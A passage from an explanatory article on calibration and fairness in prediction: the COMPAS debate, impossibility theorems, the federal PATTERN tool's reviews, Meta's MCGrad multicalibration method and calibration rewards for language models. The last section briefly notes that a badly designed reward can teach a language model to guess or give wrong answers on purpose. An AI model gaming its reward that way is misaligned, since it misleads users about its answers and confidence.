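| Arrested again, among those flagged (positive predictive value, PPV) | 63% | 59% |
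| Arrested again, among those rated low | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica's 2016 criticism was based on false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as White defendants who did not reoffend to be flagged as higher risk, while White defendants who reoffended were more likely than Black defendants who reoffended to be rated low risk.

In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected the charge of racial bias. It claimed "accuracy equity", meaning that the scores ranked people equally well in both groups, and "predictive parity", meaning that flagged people reoffended at the same rate whatever their race. ProPublica's own figures mostly support this. The share of flagged people who reoffended (the PPV) differed by only four percentage points between the groups, and the chance of ranking a pair of defendants correctly was 62.3% for Black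 defendants and 62.5% for White ones. Within each risk category, Black defendants reoffended somewhat more often than White defendants, so by this standard the scores slightly understated Black defendants' risk.

COMPAS scores are ranks, not probabilities, so nobody can check whether a 7 matches an observed frequency. Auditors can check only the weaker property that a 7 means the same risk for everyone.

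The data also contained an error. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), ProPublica dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had. This raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The FPR and FNR barely changed, because the FPR is calculated only from people who did not reoffend and the FNR only from those who did. The PPV depends on both groups, so correcting the base rate while holding the error rates fixed would lower the overall PPV from 61% to about 52%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, but its data are unreliable for estimating how much risk a COMPAS score represents.

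### Why the error rates differ

A short formula connects the rows of the table. Take $N$ people, of whom a share $b$ reoffend. The tool correctly flags $(1-\text{FNR})\,bN$ of them. For each correct flag there are $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$ false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false flags, and dividing that by the $(1-b)N$ people who do not reoffend gives

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\times(1-\text{FNR}).$$

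The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this result in 2016. If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their FPRs have to differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend (base rate) | 500 (0.5) | 300 (0.3) |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
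| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| FPR | 150/500 = 0.30 | 90/700 ≈ 0.13 |

Flagged people reoffend at the same rate in both groups, and the tool flags the same share of reoffenders in each. But a person who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

The formula is arithmetic and does not depend on how the tool works, so it applies equally to a judge who sorts defendants by instinct. It requires only that all the rates be calculated for the same people, outcome and cut-off, and that the tool flag at least one reoffender. The two groups can have equal PPV and equal error rates only if their base rates are equal or the PPV is 1, in which case nobody is wrongly flagged in either group.

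With the same PPV and FNR as Black defendants, White defendants in Broward County would have had an FPR of 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. So most of the gap ProPublica found would have remained even if the tool had met Northpointe's standard exactly and missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

### The same conflict without a cut-off

A court could avoid the cut-off by using the score itself. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved that the conflict remains. They set three conditions:

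1. The scores are calibrated within each group.
2. People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
3. People who do reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three only if the base rates are equal or the prediction is perfect, with a score of 0 for everyone who does not reoffend and 1 for everyone who does.

The core of the proof is short. Let $x$ be the average score of people who do not reoffend and $y$ that of people who do. Calibration implies that a group's average score equals its base rate, so

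$$(1-b)\,x + b\,y = b, \quad\text{or}\quad (1-b)\,x = b\,(1-y).$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, this equation has to hold for two different values of $b$. That is possible only if $x = 0$ and $y = 1$.

For example, a calibrated tool might give only two scores, 20% and 80%. In a group with a base rate of 50%, half the people get each score. The average score is 32% for people who do not reoffend and 68% for those who do. In a group with a base rate of 30%, only one person in six gets the 80% score, and the averages fall to 23% for people who do not reoffend and 47% for those who do. The scores are calibrated in both groups, but people who do not reoffend score nine points higher on average in the first group.

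It would be reasonable to ask for less than exact equality. Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved an approximate version: if the three conditions nearly hold, the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect. The equation above gives a sense of the size. If conditions 2 and 3 hold exactly, the gap between average score and base rate must differ between the two groups by

$$(b_1-b_2)\,\bigl(1-(y-x)\bigr).$$

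In the group with a base rate of 50%, the two-score tool has $y - x = 0.36$ and an AUROC of 0.80, which is good for predicting reoffending. If a tool of that quality had equal average scores across groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, its calibration errors would have to differ by 13 percentage points, such as 6.5 too low in one group and 6.5 too high in the other. With ProPublica's base rates of 51% and 39%, the difference would be about 8 points, or 4 in each group. Some courts might accept an error of that size, so the theorem allows a compromise when the base rates are close.

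### Which standard to prefer

The argument for calibration is that without it, a score of 7 could correspond to different risks in different groups, and a judge would have to know the defendant's race to interpret it. Equalizing error rates can also leave flagged people in different groups with different risks of reoffending. If the invented tool had an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.3 in both groups, 78% of the people it flagged in group A would reoffend, but only 60% in group B. To equalize the error rates, a court would usually need different cut-offs for the two groups, and would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group.

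Those who argue for equal error rates, as ProPublica did, focus on people who are flagged as likely to reoffend but would not have done so. These people may lose months of freedom, and it does not help them that the flag is equally reliable for everyone. If one racial group contains far more of them, the tool adds to a burden that the group already carries.

A calibrated tool can also be plainly unfair. Suppose a court gave every Black defendant in Broward County a score of 51%, the group's base rate, and assessed White defendants individually and accurately. The scores would be calibrated in both groups. But with a cut-off of 50%, the court would flag every Black defendant, so the FPR for Black defendants would be 100%. A large difference in error rates is therefore a good reason to check whether a tool leaves out information that would separate low-risk from high-risk people in one group.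 It doesn't prove that the tool is biased, though, because the difference can also come from base rates.

### PATTERN, the federal prison tool

The First Step Act of 2018 required the US prison system to adopt a risk assessment. The resulting tool, PATTERN (Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs), adds up points for age, criminal record, conduct in prison and completed programs, and sorts people into minimum, low, medium and high risk. It has separate scales for men and women, and for general (any) and violent reoffending.

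Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of time credits for every 30 days they take part in approved programs. Those rated minimum or low on both the general and the violent scale can earn five more days. Some people have little chance of getting those ratings. On the general scale for men, being under 26 adds 35 points and the longest criminal record adds 40. Deductions for education, programs, work and drug treatment status total at most 22, so a man under 26 with such a record scores at least 53, above the low level's maximum of 39.

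The Act also requires the Attorney General to "review, validate, and release publicly" the system every year, as the Department of Justice's *2020 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* explains. Despite this annual duty, the newest PATTERN review on the official list, the Federal Bureau of Prisons' *AG Reports on FSA*, in January 2026 was the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024). It covers 35,136 men and 5,157 women released between October 2018 and September 2019. It defines general reoffending as any rearrest or return to federal custody within three years, except for traffic offenses other than drunk driving.

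### How the reviews test for over- and underprediction

Like COMPAS, PATTERN states no probability, so the reviews test whether the same score means the same risk for every racial group. They call a failure "differential prediction". For each of the four scales, the reviewers fit the equation

$$\log\frac{P(\text{reoffends})}{1-P(\text{reoffends})} = \alpha + \beta\times\text{score} + \gamma_g,$$

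where $\gamma_g$ is a constant for racial group $g$ and is zero for White people. A negative $\gamma_g$ means that members of the group reoffend less often than White people with the same score, so the tool overpredicts their risk in comparison. A positive one means underprediction. The reviewers then convert $\gamma_g$ into an average difference in probability. A further version of the equation lets $\beta$ vary by group, to detect gaps that grow or shrink along the scale, and it mostly found none.

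The table gives the differences for the latest group, in percentage points. An asterisk marks differences that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Compared with White people with the same score | Men, general | Men, violent | Women, general | Women, violent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | −6.6 | +4.9 | −7.9 | +1.6 |
| Hispanic | −4.3 | +1.3 | −4.4 | +0.9* |
| Native American | +12.5 | +1.4* | +11.1 | +2.2* |
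| Asian | −9.3 | −2.1* | −9.9* | −3.3* |

The smallest significant differences deserve some caution, because 16 tests at the 5% level would produce about one false alarm on average. The large differences on the general scales for Black, Hispanic and Native American men are not in doubt.

The effect is also visible in the risk levels themselves. These are the shares of men who reoffended within three years, by their level on the general scale, computed from the review's counts:

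| Level | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% | 7% | 12% |
| Low | 32% | 30% | 31% | 56% |
| Medium | 63% | 55% | 58% | 78% |
| High | 80% | 76% | 76% | 87% |

Black men rated medium risk and Native American men rated low risk reoffended at almost the same rate, 55% and 56%. Under the rules, people rated low on the general scale can still qualify for the extra credits, but people rated medium cannot.

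The test compares racial groups within each sex. PATTERN uses separate scales to account for differences between men and women, and these work fairly well. Among people rated medium risk, 59% of men and 56% of women reoffended. Broward County used a single COMPAS scale for both sexes, and ProPublica estimated that 61% of men and 48% of women rated high risk reoffended.

Every comparison is with White people of the same sex, so the test would not detect an error that affected everyone equally. If rearrests fell by a fifth in all groups, for example, each score would correspond to a lower risk than before, but the differences between groups might hardly change.

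### What base rates do not explain

A gap in error rates can be larger than the impossibility results require, as PATTERN's figures show. Among men who did not reoffend, the general scale put 41% of Black men and 19% of White men in the medium or high levels. The base rates were 50% for Black men and 43% for White men. If Black men had had the same PPV and FNR as White men, the formula gives an FPR of 25%, so the base rates alone account for only a small part of the gap. Overprediction contributes to the rest, as does the higher average score of Black men, which would put more of them above a common cut-off even if the tool were calibrated.

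The case of Black women is clearer. Their average score was almost the same as White women's (20.5 against 20.3), but 27% of them reoffended, compared with 34% of White women. If PPV and FNR had been equal for the two groups, Black women's FPR would have been about 8%, below White women's 11%, but it was 13%.

### What successive reviews found and changed

The first review, released in January 2021, found mistakes in how the developers had scored and coded the items. The Bureau of Prisons corrected the scoring errors on its forms, and the consultants used corrected data to rebuild the tool as version 1.3. The Department of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) reported an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79 for version 1.3. But the new version overpredicted general reoffending by Black, Hispanic and Asian people, and a check of the original data showed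 that the earlier version had done the same. The department acknowledged that the new version would "neither exacerbate nor solve" the racial bias, according to the National Criminal Justice Association's *DOJ Tweaks Risk Assessment Tool to Help Minority Prisoners*.

When the department adopted version 1.3 in April 2022, the Attorney General also moved the cut-offs between risk levels on the general scales. This reduced the tool's racial impact but could not remove differential prediction, which is tested by comparing people with the same score, wherever the cut-offs lie. The next two reviews found that differential prediction persisted. Overprediction for Black women grew from 6.9 points among those released in fiscal year 2018 to 7.9 points among those released in 2019. Between the same two release years, it also grew for Black men but fell from about 6 to just over 4 points for Hispanic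 men.

Under the law, disparities should be "reduced to the greatest extent possible", but the reviews set no threshold for making a change. Correcting scores by race would be statistically easy. Judging from the review's odds ratios, subtracting six or seven points from Black men's general scores would roughly close their gap with White men, while Native American men would need 12 to 14 points added. But two prisoners of different races with identical records would then have different scores, which is hard to defend in a prison system, and the change would worsen the position of Native Americans. Multicalibration applies corrections of this kind to many groups at once, and it raises the same objection wherever race defines the groups.

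There is also some doubt about which tool is now in use. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the department's 2025 inventory lists PATTERN as "agentic" AI in use since July 2025. But PATTERN has been in use since January 2020, and version 1.3 is a table of points that anyone can add up by hand. The entry may be a mistake, but if the department has replaced the table, no published review covers the replacement.

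### Rearrest is not reoffending

Nobody observes all the crimes that released people commit. To measure reoffending, ProPublica used new arrests, and the PATTERN reviews use rearrests and returns to custody. An arrest depends on where the police look as well as on what a person does, and some people are arrested for things they did not do.

Suppose 40% of the people in each of two groups commit a new crime, but police arrest 60% of the offenders in one group and 75% in the other. The rearrest rates are then 24% and 30%. A tool calibrated to rearrests will score the second group six percentage points higher on average, even though both groups reoffend at the same rate, and an audit against rearrests will not detect the error. Predicting cost in place of illness is the same kind of error, except that here the better outcome, reoffending itself, is missing from the records.

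If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same conduct, PATTERN's true overprediction on the general scales is larger than the 6.6 and 7.9 points measured, and the apparent 4.9-point underprediction of violent reoffending by Black men would be smaller or might disappear. Changes in policing over time could also affect the figures, but the reviewers found that these changes do not fully explain the result for Black women, because overprediction was already present in the data used to develop the tool.

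In September 2023, the Bureau of Prisons announced a project with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a measure of reconviction. Using convictions would exclude arrests that don't lead to a conviction, but it would also miss crimes that prosecutors drop or cannot prove, and it would reflect any differences in how courts treat the groups. Fewer people would count as reoffending, which would make errors harder to detect. An audit could report both rearrests and reconvictions, and a gap that appears in both would be harder to attribute to policing alone.

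### People who are detained produce no outcome

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can find out what the defendant would have done if released. Banks likewise can't find out whether the applicants they reject would have repaid. The problem is worse if the judge uses information that the score lacks, such as a threat made in court.

Suppose a score correctly gives 1,000 defendants a 60% risk of reoffending if released. The judge detains the 400 who seem most dangerous, 320 of whom would have reoffended. Of the 600 people released, 280 reoffend, or 47%. An auditor who looks only at those released will wrongly conclude that the score overpredicts by 13 points. Counting the detained as people who did not reoffend lowers the rate further, to 28%. Without further assumptions, the auditor can say only that the true rate lies between 28%, if none of the detained would have reoffended,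 and 68%, if all of them would have.

If judges detain the two racial groups by different standards, the error also differs between them, and a comparison of calibration by race can get the direction of the difference wrong. ProPublica partly addressed this by excluding time spent behind bars from one analysis that followed people over time. That adjusts for how long people were free to reoffend, but it cannot supply outcomes for those who stayed in jail. Where a court assigns cases to judges at random, an auditor can learn more by comparing strict judges with lenient ones, because lenient judges release some people whom strict ones would have detained.

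This problem affects the PATTERN reviews less because they start with people released from prison. They still leave out prisoners serving long sentences, people with an active detainer (a request from another authority to take them into custody), and most of those who entered federal prison before September 2006. So far, they have also covered only people released before PATTERN came into use in January 2020, so the tool could not have influenced the outcomes used to test it. The next group will include people whose scores helped determine how soon they were released and who spent their first months of freedom in the pandemic, when arrest patterns may have changed for reasons unrelated to risk.

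## Meta's prediction models: calibration for many subgroups at once

The PATTERN reviews check a handful of racial groups, but an online platform shows ads and posts to people who differ in country, age, device and much else. Its predictions may be wrong for any combination of these. Meta corrects such errors with a method named MCGrad, which does not need a list of groups.

### What a wrong click probability does to an auction

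Many online advertisers pay only when someone clicks. To choose between ads, the platform multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the predicted probability of a click, which gives the expected value of showing the ad once.

Take an invented auction in which a shoe shop bids €1 per click and a hotel bids €2. Among viewers in one country, the true click rate is 3% for the shoe ad and 2% for the hotel ad, so one display is worth 3 cents to the shop and 4 cents to the hotel. The ad with the higher predicted value wins, and the advertiser pays the lowest price per click at which it would still have won. Suppose the model is right about the shoe ad but may be wrong about the hotel ad:

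| Predicted click rate for the hotel ad | Winner | Price per click | Revenue per 1,000 displays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (correct) | Hotel | €1.50 | €30 |
| 1.2% (too low) | Shoe shop | €0.80 | €24 |
| 3% (too high) | Hotel | €1.00 | €20 |

If the prediction is too low, the wrong ad wins. If it is too high, the right ad wins but the hotel pays a third less than it should.

AUROC can miss both errors, because multiplying every viewer's click probability for the hotel ad by 0.6 leaves the viewers' ranking unchanged. An error common to all ads would do no harm here, since halving both predictions changes neither the winner nor the price. The harmful errors affect some ads or viewers more than others, and they can cancel out in an overall calibration check. A feed that scores posts by adding weighted probabilities of a comment, a share and a complaint has the same problem, because an error in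 one probability changes the total.

*MCGRAD* (Tax, Perini and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Meta's method, lists advertising, content ranking and content moderation among the uses of calibrated predictions. It does not say which products Meta's own models serve.

### A target for every group in a collection

MCGrad aims at multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defined for a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups that may overlap. For a group $S$, let $S_v$ be the members to whom the model gives probability $v$. The model is $\alpha$-multicalibrated if

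$$\bigl|\,v-\mathbb{E}_{i\in S_v}[p_i^*]\,\bigr|\le\alpha \quad\text{for every } S\in\mathcal{C} \text{ and every } v,$$

apart from a small share of each group for which $S_v$ has too few members. Here $p_i^*$ is the probability of the outcome for person $i$, given everything the model could know about that person. Nobody observes it, so an audit compares $v$ with the share of $S_v$ who turn out positive.

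The collection could contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, such as women under 30 in Brazil with an old phone. A larger collection gives a stronger guarantee. The invented court that gave every Black defendant the same score would fail if the collection also contained the group of Black defendants with no earlier arrests. If the collection contains every possible group, the target becomes strong calibration, which medical statisticians consider unattainable.

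An auditor who searches the outcomes afterwards will always find some group that did better than predicted, but its members may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore include only groups that a limited computation could pick out from the data in advance.

They chose to strengthen calibration this way instead of equalizing error rates, which usually conflicts with calibration. But multicalibration does not correct a misleading choice of outcome, such as predicting cost in place of illness.

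Adding groups increases computing time more than it increases the data required. For the algorithm in the 2017 paper, going from a thousand groups to a million at most doubles the number of cases that the guarantee requires, but multiplies the running time by about a thousand. Halving the tolerance $\alpha$ multiplies the required number of cases by about 45.

### Why correcting a group lowers the squared error

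The algorithm looks for a group and a predicted value with too large a gap, shifts those predictions to close it, and repeats. Each shift also makes the model more accurate. Suppose a group contains a share $s$ of all cases, and its outcomes $y$ exceed its predictions $f$ by $d$ on average. Adding $d$ to every prediction in the group changes the group's mean squared error by

$$\mathbb{E}[(y-f-d)^2]-\mathbb{E}[(y-f)^2] = -2d\,\mathbb{E}[y-f]+d^2 = -2d^2+d^2=-d^2.$$

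Correcting an average error of $d$ in a share $s$ of cases lowers the Brier score over all cases by $s\times d^2$. If the model is off by 0.1 on average for 5% of traffic, the correction lowers the score by $0.05\times0.1^2=0.0005$. The reliability term of the Brier score is the sum of these reductions over groups of cases with equal forecasts.

This also explains why the process ends. Correcting one group can worsen calibration in another that overlaps with it, but the total error always falls. A model with a Brier score of 0.1 can go through at most 200 corrections that each lower the score by 0.0005.

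Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also proved that, for any given model, some multicalibrated model has a squared error at most $6\alpha$ higher. That bound is loose. With $\alpha=0.01$, it allows squared error to rise by 0.06, while the courier's forecasts beat the constant forecast by only 0.0044. The derivation above is more reassuring because it shows that each correction reduces squared error.

But it assumes that $d$ is the true gap. If somebody estimates the gap from $n$ cases with a rate near $p$, the expected improvement on new cases is only about

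$$s\left(d^2-\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\right).$$

With 1,000 cases and a click rate of 2%, chance alone produces gaps of about 0.44 percentage points. Correcting a real gap smaller than that makes the model worse on average. A method that searches through thousands of groups will also find many gaps that are due only to chance.

### How MCGrad finds the groups

Tax and colleagues found that engineers often could not say which groups mattered. The engineers also did not want to tune another set of parameters, and they would not accept worse accuracy in exchange for multicalibration. MCGrad therefore needs only the features that may define groups, such as country and device, and searches for the groups itself.

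It does this with gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree splits cases by yes/no questions until each ends up in a "leaf", and boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors that the earlier ones left. MCGrad works as follows:

1. Split the data at random into a training part and a validation part, and convert the existing model's probabilities $f_0$ into log-odds $F_0$.
2. Fit boosted trees that correct these log-odds, using the features and also the current prediction as inputs.
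3. Add the correction to the log-odds and multiply the sum by a fitted constant close to 1. Boosting deliberately makes each tree's correction too small, and the constant makes up for this.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new predictions as inputs.
5. After each round, compute the logarithmic loss on the validation part. Stop when it gets worse, and keep the number of rounds before that happened.
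6. Fit the chosen number of rounds again on all the data.

Because the trees in step 2 take the prediction as an input, a leaf can combine a group with a range of predictions, as the definition of multicalibration requires. For example, a leaf might contain phone users in France whose predicted click rate is between 2% and 3%. MCGrad needs several rounds because each correction changes which cases have predictions in that range, and the new set of cases may also be miscalibrated.

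Early stopping is the main protection against harm. If even the first round makes the validation loss worse, MCGrad discards it and returns the original model. Among the cases with the lowest click probabilities, a small leaf may also contain no clicks by chance, and the trees would then push its predictions towards zero. To guard against this, MCGrad requires the sum of $f(1-f)$ over a leaf to be at least 20, which takes about 80 cases at a prediction of 50% but about 2,000 at 1%.

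Tax and colleagues chose the default settings by testing candidates on 35 of Meta's internal datasets. They kept only settings that never worsened the logarithmic loss or the area under the precision-recall curve (PRAUC), a measure of discrimination that gives most weight to the positive cases. From those, they picked the settings with the lowest average multicalibration error.

### The error measure and the public benchmarks

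The multicalibration error (MCE) that Tax and colleagues use starts from cutoff calibration error, the largest total error over any interval of predictions, divided by the number of cases. They call it ECCE, compute it in each group $h$, divide by the size of error that chance would produce, and take the worst group:

$$\text{MCE}=\max_{h}\frac{\text{ECCE}_h}{\sigma_h},\qquad \sigma_h=\frac{1}{n_h}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in h}f_i(1-f_i)}.$$

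The ratio averages about 1.6 for a calibrated model and a single large group. The courier's ratio for all parcels is 1.4, so its forecasts look calibrated overall. But among the 400 city parcels with a forecast of 0.6, 300 arrived on time instead of the expected 240, and the ratio for this group is 6.1.

MCE measures the strength of the evidence for miscalibration, so it grows with the amount of data. On a medical survey of 11,000 people, the uncorrected model had an MCE of 4.0. On census data covering 3.2 million people, it was 87. On an absolute scale, however, both errors were about 0.027. A written target would therefore need to use the absolute version.

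Tax and colleagues compared MCGrad with other methods on 11 public datasets, with logistic regression as the model to correct. They measured MCE over a very large set of automatically generated groups, and again over a short list of groups that earlier researchers had drawn up:

| Method | Average reduction in MCE, generated groups | Average reduction in MCE, listed groups |
|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56% | 54% |
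| A single round of boosted trees with listed groups | 12% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 10% | 16% |
| The 2017 algorithm | 1% | 36% |

MCGrad's result on the listed groups is impressive because, unlike the single-round method and the 2017 algorithm, it did not have those groups as inputs. With 1,000 groups, it also took only about 20 microseconds per prediction, compared with 1,300 for the single-round method and 5,000 for the 2017 algorithm.

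MCGrad improved the logarithmic loss by 10% on average, but this probably reflects the limits of logistic regression as much as the benefits of multicalibration. Boosted trees can learn patterns that logistic regression cannot represent, so adding them would improve such a model even if multicalibration were not the goal. Isotonic regression remained slightly better at overall calibration. On a mortgage dataset, MCGrad raised the overall calibration error from 0.0036 to 0.0044, though chance could explain the difference.

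### Results on Meta's own models

Meta's production models are a harder test. According to Tax and colleagues, MCGrad runs on hundreds of them and produces more than a million predictions a second. The strongest evidence comes from experiments with 27 models on Looper, a Meta platform that trains models and compares versions on real traffic. The existing versions were already boosted trees with Platt scaling. In 24 of the 27 experiments, the version with MCGrad did significantly better on the chosen evaluation metric and replaced the existing one.

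In the four of these models for which Tax and colleagues still had detailed data, PRAUC rose by between 1% and 33%. Platt scaling normally keeps predictions in the same order, and a statistical correction that uses only the forecast, as Platt scaling does, cannot improve resolution. MCGrad also uses the features, so it can separate people to whom the old model gave the same probability, which makes it partly an extension of the model as well as a recalibration method.

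On another internal platform, they evaluated models with and without MCGrad on stored test data, 120 models in one period and 65 in another. ECE improved for 86% of the models in both periods. The table shows the change for the median model and the point beyond which the worst tenth of models lay:

| Measure | Median, first period | Worst tenth, first period | Median, second period | Worst tenth, second period |
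|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | −54% | +8% or more | −58% | +26% or more |
| Logarithmic loss (lower is better) | −1.4% | +0.02% or more | −0.9% | +1.8% or more |
| PRAUC (higher is better) | +0.3% | −2.1% or worse | +0.1% | −4.9% or worse |

The models on this platform had no earlier calibration step, so Platt scaling alone might have achieved much of the reduction in ECE. The typical gain in accuracy was small. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the worst cases and attributed them mostly to engineers' mistakes, such as using training and test data from clearly different populations. That explanation is plausible, but it also exposes a weakness in early stopping, which validates on a random part of the training data and so cannot detect a difference between that data and the cases the model will meet later. They acknowledge that MCGrad may do harm when conditions change.

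Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at Meta. The software and benchmark code are public, but outsiders cannot inspect the production models or their outcomes. The production results also omit MCE, so they show that the models usually became more accurate and better calibrated overall, but not how far any of them was from the target of calibration within groups. The paper claims that multicalibration has business value because PRAUC tends to move with business results, but it does not report revenue.

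### How many rounds to run

*On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (Haimovich, Linder and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeating the rounds eventually produces a model that is multicalibrated on the training data, which the 2025 paper had not proved. Four of the five authors work at Meta, and the fifth did part of the work as a visitor there. The smallest change between successive predictions over $T$ rounds shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$. The multicalibration error on the training data shrinks with it, down to a floor that depends on how well the trees fit in each round. In the worst case, making the error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many rounds.

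More rounds can increase the error on new cases, because later rounds increasingly fit gaps that arose by chance in the training data. Haimovich and colleagues ran 20 rounds on five public datasets, with 20 random splits of each into training and test data. The training error kept falling, but on several datasets the test error fell at first and then rose, by up to a third on the smaller ones. The test error was lowest within the first two rounds on datasets with at most 2,000 cases, and at around the sixth round on those with more than 20,000.

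Their theory for new cases supports the same conclusion. It suggests that the number of rounds should grow with the cube root of the sample size, so eight times as much data justifies twice as many rounds. The guaranteed error then shrinks only with the sixth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 64 times as much data. They do not claim this rate is the best possible. The proof also assumes that the weak learners respond smoothly to the current prediction, which trees with sharp splits do not.

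Users have to choose the number of rounds on data that the trees have not seen. MCGrad's *Methods Module*, part of the public software's documentation, lists settings for early stopping with cross-validation and for the number of rounds. A user who fixes the number instead of using early stopping loses the main protection against harm.

### When equally calibrated models disagree

Even a well-calibrated model may treat an individual differently from another model that is just as good. In a post on a statistics blog, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes this as a problem for anyone who uses calibrated predictions to make decisions. Suppose model A predicts clicks from the viewer's device and model B from the time of day:

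| Viewers (a quarter each) | True click rate | Model A | Model B | After reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone, evening | 4% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Phone, morning | 2% | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Laptop, evening | 2% | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Laptop, morning | 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Both models are perfectly calibrated and have the same Brier score, but for half the viewers one model's prediction is three times the other's. Multicalibration for device and time together would remove the disagreement. With hundreds of features, though, some combinations will always be too rare to include.

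Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, reply that such a disagreement between two models can be used to correct them. Across the cases where one model's predictions are clearly higher than the other's, their average predictions also differ, so at least one average must differ from the observed rate. The procedure, Reconcile, shifts that model's predictions for those cases so that their average matches the observed rate, and repeats this until the two models nearly agree.

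If two models differ by more than $\varepsilon$ on a share $\alpha$ of cases, one of them predicts higher than the other by more than $\varepsilon$ on at least $\alpha/2$ of all cases. On those cases, the observed rate must differ from at least one model's average prediction by at least $\varepsilon/2$. By the $s\times d^2$ rule, correcting that model there lowers its squared error by at least $\alpha\varepsilon^2/8$. Two models that differ by more than 10 percentage points on a fifth of cases therefore cannot both be the best available, because correcting one of them would lower its squared error by at least 0.00025.

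The last column of the table shows that the click models now agree everywhere and are more accurate, but they still predict 3% instead of 4% for phone users in the evening. Roth and colleagues claim only that the models will agree, not that their predictions will be correct. They also accept that the models will still differ on a few people, and suggest sending those cases to human experts or using whichever prediction favours the person. A lender or a court could do that if the models differed on 1% of cases, but not if they differed on half.

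Du, Ngo and Wu (2025), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, object that reconciled models can lead to worse decisions. In their example, a hospital treats anyone with a predicted risk above 50%. With one choice of numbers, it looks like this:

| Patients (half each) | True risk | First model | Second model | First model after reconciling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0% | 45% | 55% | 55% |
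| Ill | 100% | 35% | 45% | 45% |

The first model's average is 40% and the true rate is 50%, so Reconcile adds ten points to each of its predictions. Its squared error falls from 0.3125 to 0.3025, the amount given by the $s\times d^2$ rule. But the hospital's decisions get worse. Before the change it treated nobody and was wrong about half the patients. Now it treats all the healthy patients and none of the ill ones, so it is wrong about every patient.

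The example is extreme, because both models rank the patients backwards and a constant forecast of 50% would have a lower squared error, 0.25. A simple calibration check would also show that the reconciled model is miscalibrated, since none of the patients at 55% are ill. Still, the example proves that a lower squared error and full agreement do not guarantee better decisions. Du and colleagues propose ReDCal, which alternates reconciliation with decision calibration so that the models agree on almost all actions as well as probabilities. Users must list the decisions and their associated losses in advance.

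Hullman describes an approach for cases where nobody knows in advance which decisions the predictions will be used for. An omnipredictor is a model whose predictions users can adapt to any loss function in a family. The adapted predictions do almost as well as the best model from a comparison class trained for that loss. Multicalibrated models are omnipredictors for convex losses, but she doubts that many researchers have enough data for multicalibration. A platform that makes a million predictions a second may well have enough, but a hospital with 60 sepsis cases a year can barely check calibration for a single group.

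## Language models trained with a calibration reward

Meta's MCGrad corrects a model's probabilities after training. For a language model that writes "80% sure" after an answer, developers can instead use a training reward that depends on both the answer and the stated confidence. In experiments, this has sharply reduced calibration error, usually with little loss of accuracy. But a language model also chooses the answer whose correctness it predicts, so a badly designed reward can teach it to give wrong answers on purpose.

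### Why a correctness reward pays for guessing

Developers often use reinforcement learning to train reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The model produces several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The score is usually a correctness reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

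If a model receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, an answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average. "I don't know" matches no answer key and earns 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right does better on average. The model's stated confidence does not affect the reward, so training does nothing to keep it accurate.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. After training with a correctness reward, the model answered 63.0% of the test questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37. A model with the same accuracy that gave 100% confidence for every answer would have the same ECE. Almost all of the trained model's confidences were above 90%, and its AUROC was 0.50, no better than chance.

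Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration, but their HotpotQA figures only partly support this. Before training, the model had an accuracy of 39.7% and an ECE of 0.53. Training made it right more often while it stayed very confident, so the gap between its confidence and its accuracy narrowed. On six other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration worsened, with ECE rising from 0.40 to 0.46.

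### A reward for both correctness and confidence

Their alternative is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $y=1$ for a right answer and $y=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y-(q-y)^2,$$

which is the correctness reward minus the squared error of the Brier score.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong |
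|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
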